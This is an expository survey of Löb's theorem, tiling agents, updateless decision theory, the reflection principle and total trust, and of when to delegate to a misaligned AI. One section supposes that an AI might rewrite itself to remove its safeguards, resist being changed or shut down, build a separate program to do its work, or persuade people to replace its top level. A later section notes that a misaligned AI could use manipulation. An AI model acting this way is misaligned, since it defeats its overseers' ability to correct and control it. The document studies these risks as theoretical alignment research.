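### Löb's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorems use a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not provable." The logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is provable", and Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □A mean "T proves A". Then

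$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box A \rightarrow A), \text{ then } T \vdash A$$

where the symbol ⊢ also means "proves". In words, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when T proves A anyway. In particular, T proves Henkin's sentence.

The proof starts with an arbitrary claim A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "If T proves L, then A."

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe, so T also proves that it proves L. Since L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A", T can put the two together and prove A.
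2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves A, then A". With step 2, this gives a proof of "if T proves L, then A".
4. That claim is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By step 1, T proves A.

If A is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The quoted statement is equivalent to the consistency of T, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows.

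The chocolate program fails for the same reason. A copy of the program is good only if every program that T proves good really is good. This includes a program that refuses the chocolate, so to prove the copy good, T must prove "if T proves that the refuser is good, then the refuser is good". By Löb's theorem, T can prove that statement only if it also proves that the refuser is good. The refuser is not good, so if T proves no falsehoods, the program cannot accept its own copy. Even if the designer knows that T is perfectly reliable, the program can't conclude that from T alone.

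Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem. According to Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length in 2016 and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two programs play the game, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If T proves that both cooperate, each program can find the proof, so both will cooperate. T can prove this implication from the programs' definitions. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that both cooperate, and they do.

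### Weaker axioms in each generation

An agent can use a stronger theory to justify trusting a weaker one. Let T+1 be T together with axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axioms about T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons from T+1 can approve a successor that reasons from T. But if the first agent uses T+100, its successor can use at most T+99, and the hundredth successor can use at most T.

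Starting with infinitely many axioms doesn't stop the levels from running out. An agent that starts with T+1, T+2 and all the other finite levels combined can give its first successor T plus any finite number, but each later successor must then get a lower level. Logicians extend the numbering beyond the finite levels with the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

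An agent that passes on weaker axioms builds a successor that can't solve some of the problems the agent can. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which may grow many new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The general proof is easy with additional axioms stating that arithmetic's proofs are correct.

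### Two technical escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to stop the countdown. One idea, which fails in its simplest form, is to number the theories upwards, as $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, and to give each an axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. Each agent could then approve a successor that uses the next theory, without end. But adding 1 to every index turns a proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$, and $T_0$ can prove this. $T_0$ can therefore prove that its own proofs are correct, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

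The repair adds a condition to the axiom in $T_n$, which now applies only if the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. This can be checked by calculation for any particular $n$, so every agent in the series can confirm that its own axiom applies. But $T_0$ can't prove that the condition holds for every $n$, because that would prove ZF consistent, and so it can no longer shift its proofs up by one. If $T_0$ assumed that the condition always held, the old argument would work again and produce a contradiction. $T_0$ therefore proves that the condition fails for some $n$, which leaves an agent with these axioms bizarrely certain that ZF is inconsistent.

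The second way around the obstacle uses a number κ whose value the agent doesn't know. The axioms state that if κ is greater than 0, anything they prove about κ is true of κ − 1. If a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. These axioms are consistent, because they hold trivially when κ is 0, and if they hold for one value they hold for the next. A designer reasoning from outside the system can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, and therefore that the agents are safe for any number of steps. But it isn't clear what κ would represent to the agent, or why a rational agent would believe such axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as evidence that the obstacle is not absolute, not as realistic ways for an agent to think.

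Another failed attempt to let an agent rely on its own proofs defines an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This makes "if T proves that the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable" true by definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, including the dangerous ones.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's result uses a similar circular definition that does not collapse. Here a program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. The program accepts a successor exactly when it can prove that the successor is good. To accept its own copy, it must prove that every successor the copy accepts is provably good. The proof takes one line, because the copy accepts only successors it can prove are good. A program that refuses the chocolate still fails the test,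 because the requirement to take it does not depend on what T can prove.

In the original design, the program needed one proof to show that all future proofs, however long, would be correct. In the new one, it only needs to show that a proof will exist whenever a new successor appears. Payor acknowledges that the idea isn't new, and someone had suggested it about 13 years earlier. The new program also accepts the original as a successor, along with every successor the original would have accepted.

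The guarantee still depends on T being reliable. The first program takes the chocolate, and T proves that the second is good. If what T proves is true, the second also takes the chocolate, and so on along the chain. But the designer has to assume that T's proofs are correct, because the program never concludes this itself. The design is also brittle. It rejects a program that accepts successors after finding a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because T can't show that the proof of goodness then actually exists. Most people would consider that program about as trustworthy as the first. An agent that can approve only successors whose checking procedure closely matches its own can't make much use of a successor with a better way of reasoning.

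### Logics of belief that avoid the theorem

Löb's theorem also applies to belief. Philosophers and game theorists often model a rational agent's beliefs with the logic KD45, in which the agent believes every theorem, draws the consequences of its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and has positive introspection (if it believes something, it believes that it believes it). Ahrenbach points out that once the agent's language includes self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem works with "believes" in place of "proves". Since "the agent does not believe that 0 = 1" is a theorem, the agent believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes that 0 = 1.

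Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes a claim only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows the claim. In the weaker one, only its knowledge must leave that possibility open. The drawback is that an agent may believe something without believing that it does. Ahrenbach also considers a stronger axiom, under which an agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge, but rejects it because it would restore positive introspection and because a realistic agent should be more modest.

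These logics avoid Löb's theorem but not every paradox of self-reference. They keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Together these are enough to derive a contradiction from the sentence "I do not know this sentence", which is the knower paradox. The same paradox does not arise for belief, because a belief can be false. But the axioms do not lead an agent to believe that its own beliefs are true in general, so it would need some further reason to approve a successor that forms beliefs in the same way.

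### Why probability helps

An agent may not need to give up positive introspection entirely. As Demski and colleagues note, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not carry over to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Step 1 in the proof of Löb's theorem relies on T proving that it proves L whenever it proves L. The agent that Christiano and colleagues described in 2013 has only an approximate counterpart of this ability, because it knows its own credences only to within an infinitesimal error, and the proof allows no error.

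No other proof could succeed either, because the probabilistic version of the theorem is false. Suppose the agent has credence 0 in "0 = 1" and is certain that this credence is below 0.01. It is then certain of "if my credence in '0 = 1' is at least 0.95, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the condition is false. If a version of Löb's theorem held for credences of 0.95, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1. This counterexample doesn't carry over to provability, because a consistent theory can't prove that it will never prove "0 = 1".

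An agent of this kind could trust an identical copy to within any margin of error, without giving it weaker axioms. Armstrong's remark removed a barrier but did not show that any particular agent would leave itself unchanged. The 2013 agent's credences are also uncomputable. Logical inductors are computable, and by the self-trust theorem they come to trust their own later credences. Payor doubts that this is enough, because a safety argument needs reason to think the probabilities are sensible on the questions that matter, and a logical inductor's prices may be arbitrary for any finite period. Demski, by contrast, has lost interest in the proof-based approach and considers expected utility a better description of how agents choose than a search for proofs that each action is safe.

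### Updateless decision theory

An agent that maximizes expected utility may still want to rewrite itself for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, a being called Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads.

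Suppose the coin has landed heads. An agent that conditionalizes on this sees a choice between losing $10 and losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to win 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars on average, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. If the agent cares only about its average winnings, it would pay up to $45 before the toss to have itself rewritten as one that hands over the money, so its design does not tile.

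Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also from 2009, removes the motive for the rewrite. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In the first version, UDT 1.0, its response to an observation $o$ is

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} E\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $u$ is utility and $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. The expectation uses the agent's prior. The observation determines which response the agent is choosing but doesn't change its credences. After heads, the agent pays the $10, even though it is certain that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. Anyone who thinks an agent should act on everything it knows will find this hard to accept.

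UDT 1.0 can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent has credence 0.8 that its other choice is red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. The same reasoning applies in the other round, and the agent ends up with $5. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies instead of single actions and always chooses green twice.

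### Theorems about agents that leave themselves alone

The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that, under an assumption called policy fairness, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Every policy that includes self-modification has an "effective" counterpart that behaves the same way from the outside without modifying anything. For example, if a policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, its counterpart has the robot pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would. Policy fairness means that a policy's expected utility depends only on this outward behaviour, so the two policies have the same expected utility.

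Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because a world could penalize every agent that didn't rewrite itself. But policy fairness excludes some ordinary reasons for a rewrite, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A robot might rewrite itself to run the same policy on less electricity, or to deal with a rival that reads its code and refuses to cooperate with programs written in a certain way.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with their first theorem because a UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. That calculation is also unrealistic, since with ten possible actions and only 20 possible observations, the agent would have to compare $10^{20}$ policies. A UDT 1.0 agent is closer to a real one because it decides how to respond to an observation when it occurs, so its earlier self does face the question of whether to trust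 a later one.

The second theorem, which covers UDT 1.0, adds an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each action that policy prescribes to be at least as good as the action it would actually take. The two-button example violates this, because "always green" is the better policy but the agent judges green to be the worse action. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By policy fairness, the effective counterpart of its policy is equally good overall. By policy coordination, the pretended modification is then at least as good as the real one, which contradicts the strict preference.

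The theorem is correct but, as Demski and colleagues themselves complain, explains little. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", which is nearly what the theorem was supposed to establish. A theorem about self-trust should derive the agent's confidence from what it knows about how it makes decisions.

### Knowing how good a choice will be

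Their third theorem does this for a narrower class of modifications. Each one changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't lead to further modifications. Suppose a warehouse robot is choosing a route today and may get a low-battery signal tomorrow. One of its options today is to rewrite itself so that it will return to its dock if the signal comes.

The proof compares this option with leaving tomorrow's choice open:

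- By a finer version of the fairness assumption, rewriting itself is worth the same as pretending to do so, given that the robot would return to the dock anyway.
- That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a response tomorrow.
- By an assumption called faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than today's best ordinary action, given that tomorrow's response will be whichever one belongs to the best combination.
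- By action coordination, the robot is certain that this response is also the one UDT 1.0 will select when it considers tomorrow's choice separately.
- The robot knows that it uses UDT 1.0, so it is already certain that it will make that selection. Rewriting itself is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

The robot never has to predict what it will do tomorrow. It reasons only about the procedure it will use, as Vingean reflection requires. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and faith in joint argmax can be written roughly as

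$$\max_{a} E\big(u \mid a \text{ today, the calculated best response tomorrow}\big) \;\geq\; \max_{a,\,a'} E\big(u \mid a \text{ today, } a' \text{ tomorrow}\big)$$

Suppose that, with today's best route, returning to the dock tomorrow is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 4. The robot hasn't finished its calculation and has credence 0.7 that the result will recommend the dock. If the recommendation gives the robot no new information about the two options, leaving the choice open is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The robot therefore prefers to rewrite itself to return to the dock, which is worth 10. Faith in joint argmax rules this case out.

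The robot might instead treat a surprising recommendation as evidence. If it expects carrying on to be worth 12 whenever the calculation recommends it, while the dock is always worth 10, then leaving the choice open is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, and the robot has no reason to rewrite itself. The assumption therefore covers much of what needs explaining about trust in a later self. Total trust, a condition for deferring to another agent's estimates, is a more precise version of this attitude. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

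An undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption by allowing an error. If the right-hand side exceeds the left by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. In the example above, ε is 1.8. The note argues that if an agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and keeps exploring, the average error shrinks to zero. But the average can approach zero even if the agent occasionally has a strong preference for rewriting itself. If this happened at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would happen only seven times in the first million steps, yet a single harmful rewrite may be permanent. The result also doesn't help an agent that makes its decision only once.

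### An updateless agent with a bad prior

The 2025 theorems also assume that the agent can form sensible expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical inductors for this. But an updateless agent follows the policy that looks best under its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent could commit to a bad policy before it had done much reasoning.

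They hope that a better theory would let the agent use what it works out later, as UDT 1.1 already can with ordinary evidence. A UDT 1.1 agent in effect learns from such evidence unless it has a good reason not to. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega bases its decision after tails on what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from those tosses and pay if it is below 10/11. An agent that had conditionalized on those tosses before the final toss would want the same policy. If Omega instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible set of practice tosses, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the tosses showed.

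Nobody has shown how to get this behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking. Such an agent's beliefs change while it calculates, even if nothing new happens, so its "observations" would have to include its whole state of belief. But a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, but Demski and colleagues still lack a tiling theorem for such an agent and only conjecture which further conditions would yield one.

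### Whether safety depends on tiling

Demski argues that many safety arguments have tiling as a precondition. If an AI can't justifiably trust itself, it may have a motive to rewrite itself, and the rewrite may remove whatever the safety argument relied on. If it would remove its safeguards given the chance, its designers have to make sure it never gets that chance. Demski and colleagues apply the same idea to trust between people and AIs. A person can justifiably trust an AI if they would have no reason to want it to decide differently. An AI that trusts people in this sense has no reason to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down.

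Sceptics answer that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving any of these problems, and that programmers often prove facts about particular programs even though no method works for all of them. This is a fair reply if an agent will change itself only a few times. But if it will change itself a billion times, and the total risk of a harmful change must stay below 1%, each change can carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. Ordinary judgement is unlikely to be that reliable. The risk could also shrink with each generation. If the risks were 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the total would stay below 2% forever, but each generation would have to be twice as good at checking its successor as the one before.

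Another suggestion is to avoid the problem by fixing the top level of a learning system and letting everything below it change. The lower levels could become very capable, and nothing would have to endorse a new top level. Demski objected that if nobody understands the lower levels, nobody can rule out that they contain agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. A fixed top level also wouldn't prevent a capable system from writing a separate program to do its work, or from persuading people to replace the top level. The suggestion is therefore most promising when people understand the system's lower levels and can control its influence on the outside world. For other systems, the question of trust remains, and it can't yet be settled with the existing theorems. Demski and colleagues accept that such results are still far from being of much practical use to designers.

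## When to defer to a future self or to another agent

The tiling theorems assume much of the trust they were meant to explain. Philosophers have asked more directly when an agent should defer to another set of credences. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that you should always defer to your own future credences. That is too strong, but a more careful condition, total trust, holds exactly when you would be willing to let another agent make any decision for you. It applies to later selves, human advisers and AI systems, and it becomes very hard to meet when the other agent has different goals from yours.

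### The reflection principle and its Dutch book

The reflection principle requires your credence in A to be $x$ on the supposition that it will later be $x$. Your present credence should therefore equal the average of your possible later credences, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

The warehouse robot from the first section obeys this rule. It has credence 0.1 that its sensor is faulty. It expects an absurd reading with probability 0.125, which would raise that credence to 0.64, and a normal reading with probability 0.875, which would lower it to about 0.023. The weighted average is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, which matches its current credence. If the average were higher, the robot would expect the reading to raise its credence on average, so it should already be more confident of a fault.

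Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, and an example that David Christensen published in 1991 shows why the defence convinced few people. LSQ is an imaginary drug that gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether you take LSQ tonight, and your present credence that you can fly is 0.01 whether you take it or not. A bookmaker can then offer you three bets, each of which looks fair to you at the time:

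- Today the bookmaker pays you 1 cent for a ticket on which you owe a dollar if you can fly. The ticket is void if you don't take the drug.
- The bookmaker also sells you, for 49 cents, a ticket that pays 98 cents if you take the drug.
- If you do take it, the bookmaker comes back tomorrow and sells you, for 99 cents, a ticket that pays you a dollar if you can fly.

If you don't take the drug, you lose the 49 cents you paid for the second ticket. If you do, you gain 49 cents on that ticket, but you lose 98 cents on the flying tickets, because you sold one for 1 cent and bought another for 99, and their payoffs cancel out. Either way, you lose 49 cents overall.

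You could avoid this loss by following the principle, but then, on the supposition that you take LSQ, you would have to be 99% confident that you can fly. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible because of cases like this. Van Fraassen (1995) compared the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him, and defended the principle with a new argument that didn't rely on Dutch books.

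### Forgetting and being fooled

LSQ makes people irrational, but credences can also get worse without any irrationality. In an example by William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect to forget it. Later you will know only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. By the reflection principle, your credence should be 0.1 now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

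Frank Arntzenius described a case in which you don't even lose the memory. Some monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of a mountain journey. Suppose you are going through the mountains. When you arrive, you will remember the journey, but you won't be able to tell whether the memories are real, so your credence that you came through the mountains will fall to 1/2. An AI system whose operators can edit its stored records could be in this position all the time.

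*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will conditionalize and that anything they come to accept as evidence will be true. LSQ violates the first condition if it raises your confidence directly, and the second if it makes you hallucinate evidence that you can fly. The spaghetti and Shangri-La cases both involve a failure to conditionalize.

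Hardly anyone is certain of either thing, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else:

$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{later}(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

$D_r$ is the amount by which you expect a later credence of $r$ in A to be too high. To calculate it, you take each piece of evidence you might really have at that point, subtract the credence you think it supports from $r$, and average the results.

Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that you will fully believe whatever he reports, so if he reports heads, your later credence in heads will be 1. But there is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong, so $D_1$ is 0.05. Your current credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, should therefore be 0.95.

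Under the same rule, the answer about LSQ depends heavily on how likely you are to take the drug. Briggs supposes that a revelation, such as God descending from the clouds and telling you that you can fly, would justify a credence of 0.99 that you can, and that any other evidence would justify only 0.001. If you will probably take the drug and the chance of a revelation is one in a million, then learning that you will be 99% confident should leave your credence near 0.001. If the chance of taking the drug is also one in a million, the two explanations of your future confidence are about equally likely, and your credence should rise to about 0.5.

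Briggs's rule is a theorem of probability, so a coherent agent already satisfies it and gets no further guidance from it. Like Bayes' theorem, it is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. For an agent to use its own later opinions sensibly, its designer would have to give it some estimate of how, and how often, its reasoning goes wrong.

Briggs also endorses deferring to one's future self in one apparent counterexample. A scientist at a small-town university has apparently strong evidence for a major discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If the scientist is certain that the coming evidence will be true and that they will respond to it properly, Briggs thinks the scientist should already doubt the discovery.

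### What the Dutch book reveals

Briggs explains the sure loss in the LSQ case by arguing that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will become incoherent. To tell them apart, Briggs checks how the bets an agent actually makes would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs.

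Suppose the coin lands so that you don't take the drug, and you make only the first two bets and lose 49 cents. In a world where you took LSQ, those two bets alone would have earned you 50 cents, 1 from the flying ticket and 49 from the other. They don't lose in every world, so by this test you are not incoherent. An agent with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation fails the test, because its bets lose money in every world.

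To keep the similar argument for conditionalization, Briggs assumes that agents can't be mistaken about their evidence, and so considers only worlds where that evidence is true. Anna Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that Briggs's test demands too much for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If she is right, we need a different test to explain why we should accept the betting argument for conditionalization but not the one for reflection.

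### Trusting an earlier self

Wolfgang Spohn's repair covers the cases that Briggs's restricted principle leaves out. If you have forgotten what you ate on Tuesday and then learn that you were certain on Tuesday evening that it was spaghetti, you should become certain again. In general, when your earlier credences were better than your present ones, your credence in A, given that your earlier credence in A was $x$, should be $x$. Spohn combines this with van Fraassen's rule, so that you follow whichever of the two states you consider superior. An agent that obeys the combined rule has a reason to keep records of what it used to believe.

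The agent itself has to judge which state is superior. Spohn argues that after a single change one state is always superior, because moving between two sets of credences that the agent considered equally good would be arbitrary, and an arbitrary change is a change for the worse. But an agent can learn about one appointment while forgetting another. Spohn suggests treating this as two changes. If the forgetting comes first, however, neither the original state nor the final one deserves complete trust, and the best guide is what the agent would have believed if it had learned the new fact without forgetting the old one. Spohn leaves open the general rule for such cases. An AI agent that runs for months and discards old records to make room for new ones would face this problem constantly.

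### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The reflection principle can also describe deference to somebody else. If you suppose that an expert's credence in A is $x$, yours should be $x$ too. Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger connected this to decisions. If the expert is certain of their own credences and shares your goals, you satisfy the principle exactly when you would be willing to let them make any decision for you. Satisfying the principle makes you willing to do so because you would adopt the expert's credences on learning them, and would then make the same choices as the expert. Letting the expert decide is therefore like getting their information without having to acquire it yourself.

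But many experts are not certain what their own credences are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. An AI can easily be modest, because a coherent agent can't know its own credences exactly if it can express self-referential sentences about them.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible states of the world and a modest expert. To make it concrete, suppose a parcel is in either bay 1 or bay 2 of a warehouse. Alice must bet on one bay, and she gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. Her credence in each bay is 0.5. An AI that shares her goals has credence 0.8 in bay 1 if the parcel is there, and 0.9 in bay 2 if the parcel is there.

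If Alice chooses for herself, either bet has an expected payoff of 0. If she lets the AI choose and the parcel is in bay 1, the AI values a bet on bay 1 at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a bet on bay 2 at −0.6, so it bets on bay 1 and wins. If the parcel is in bay 2, the AI values a bet on bay 2 at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it bets on bay 2 and wins. Delegating therefore raises Alice's expected payoff from 0 to 1, although the AI is never certain where the parcel is.

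Alice should let the AI choose, but she violates the reflection principle. If she learned that the AI's credence in bay 1 was 0.8, she could infer that the parcel was there, and her own credence would be 1. The AI can't make the same inference because it doesn't know its own credence. When the parcel is in bay 1, the AI has credence 0.2 that the parcel is in bay 2, and therefore credence 0.2 that its own credence in bay 1 is only 0.1.

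Some philosophers responded by weakening the principle. In their version, you should adopt the credences the expert would have after learning the expert's own credences. Alice and the AI pass this test, since the AI would become certain too. But Dorst and colleagues show that some terrible experts also pass. Suppose instead that the AI has credence 0.2 in whichever bay holds the parcel. If this AI learned that its credence in bay 1 was 0.2, it could infer that the parcel was in bay 1, and so could Alice. They would then agree, so this AI passes the test. But if it acts on its original credences, it bets on the wrong bay every time and loses 1.

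### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. You defer to an expert, in their sense, if for any set of options you expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as any option you could pick yourself. They then ask how your credences must relate to the expert's for this to be so. Their answer is total trust. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

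$$E_{you}\big(X \mid E_{expert}(X) \geq t\big) \geq t$$

Total trust means that if you learn the expert expects a quantity to be at least $t$, you also expect it to be at least $t$. The quantity might be the profit from a contract or the payoff of a bet. Because the condition only requires "at least" $t$, even a modest expert can satisfy it. If Alice learns that the first AI values a bet on bay 1 at 0.6 or more, she expects the bet to pay 1, which total trust allows because 1 is more than 0.6. If she learns the same about the second AI, she expects to lose 1, which violates total trust.

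The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has a similar one-sided form, but it concerns credences in sentences. Dorst and colleagues show that trusting an expert's credences is not enough, even if that trust covers every claim and every conditional credence. Their example has three possible worlds and a gamble that pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The rows below give your credences and those the expert would have in each world.

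| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Whenever you learn that the expert's credence in a claim is at least $t$, your own credence in it will also be at least $t$. But you expect the gamble to lose 0.26, even though the expert would value it at 0.3 or more and accept it in all three worlds. You already know that the expert will value it this highly, so learning it doesn't change your estimate.

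*Deference Done Better* proves that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would be willing to delegate every decision to them. To see why willingness to delegate every decision requires total trust, suppose total trust fails because you expect a shipment to be worth only 80 on learning that the expert values it at 100 or more. Suppose also that the choice is between the shipment and a fixed payment just below 100. The expert takes the shipment whenever they value it at 100 or more, and on those occasions you expect to get 80. You would do better to take the payment every time, so you should not delegate this choice.

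For the other half, suppose you would rather not delegate some decision. The proof then uses the advantage of a particular option, meaning how much better it is than whatever the expert actually chooses. The expert's estimate of this advantage reaches some positive number in exactly the cases where the expert chooses that option. The advantage is zero in those cases, so total trust fails. Only a modest expert could make this mistake, since the expert has to be unsure of what they are choosing.

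Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences. If you don't totally trust your own later credences, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against you by offering you one decision now and another later. You can decline each time, but choosing what looks best on both occasions guarantees a loss. If you do totally trust them, the bookmaker can't do this, as long as the payoffs of the options don't depend on what your later credences turn out to be. Someone who expects to take LSQ is open to such a loss because they rightly distrust their later self.

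### When the other agent wants something else

In all these results, the expert shares your goals. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption and ask when a person should leave a decision to a misaligned AI, one with different goals.

Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem is about delegating every decision. It assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and goals, unlike the AI that located the parcel, and that the possible decisions vary widely. Alice is then willing to delegate them all only if, on learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, she would come to share its preferences between any two actions. She would also have to agree with it about which of any two events is more likely, or at least not hold the opposite view. They call this near-perfect alignment.

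An example about rain shows why the variety of decisions matters. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 in rain and may be able to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The AI shares her goals, and its credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. Alice thinks the AI is badly underconfident. She is certain that it will rain if the AI's credence is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4. If the ticket costs between 40 and 60 cents, the AI will buy it only if its credence is 0.6, so Alice expects it to buy only if it will rain. At 50 cents, she expects to gain 25 cents by delegating and nothing by choosing for herself. The AI always buys below 40 cents and never buys above 60 cents, as Alice would. She therefore expects to lose nothing by delegating, whatever the price.

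Alice still disagrees with the AI about some of these tickets. If she learned that its credence was 0.6, she would pay 90 cents, and the AI would refuse. The disagreement costs her nothing, because she wouldn't have paid 90 cents without knowing the AI's credence. But suppose somebody offers her a 90-cent ticket that is void unless the AI's credence is 0.6. She expects to gain 5 cents on average by buying it, and the AI would turn it down.

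The proof of the theorem uses the same trick. For any disagreement between Alice and the AI, it constructs two actions that differ only when the AI has the beliefs and goals that lead to the disagreement. Real tasks rarely include choices designed around an AI's state of mind, so the theorem is mainly a warning about giving an AI unlimited authority and is much less relevant to limited tasks such as running a warehouse.

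For a particular task, Alice can compare the value of the AI's knowledge with the loss from its different goals. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice expects 2 from opening it, so she would open it. Bob, who stands for the AI, learns one of the amounts that the box does not contain. If Bob had Alice's goals, delegating would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 more or 3 less than Alice's, with equal probability, and he chooses according to his own payoff. Delegating is then worth about 1.92 to Alice, less than the 2 she expects from opening the box herself, so she should not delegate.

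In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would not open it herself, because she would lose $12.50 on average. Bob again learns one amount it doesn't contain, but he cares about the square root of each gain or loss, so a large loss matters less to him than to Alice. He therefore sometimes opens the box when she would not want him to. Delegating still earns her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if Bob charges a fixed fee of $50. That is a mistake if she wants to maximize her expected winnings, because she would lose about $27 on average. She should delegate only if the fee is below about $23.

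An AI may also have opportunities that a person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three kinds of box, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each kind of box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through Bob, so she benefits if she pays him less than 1.23. Reach can also make delegation worse, because an AI might be able to use manipulation or enter high-stakes automated negotiations that no person would have faced.

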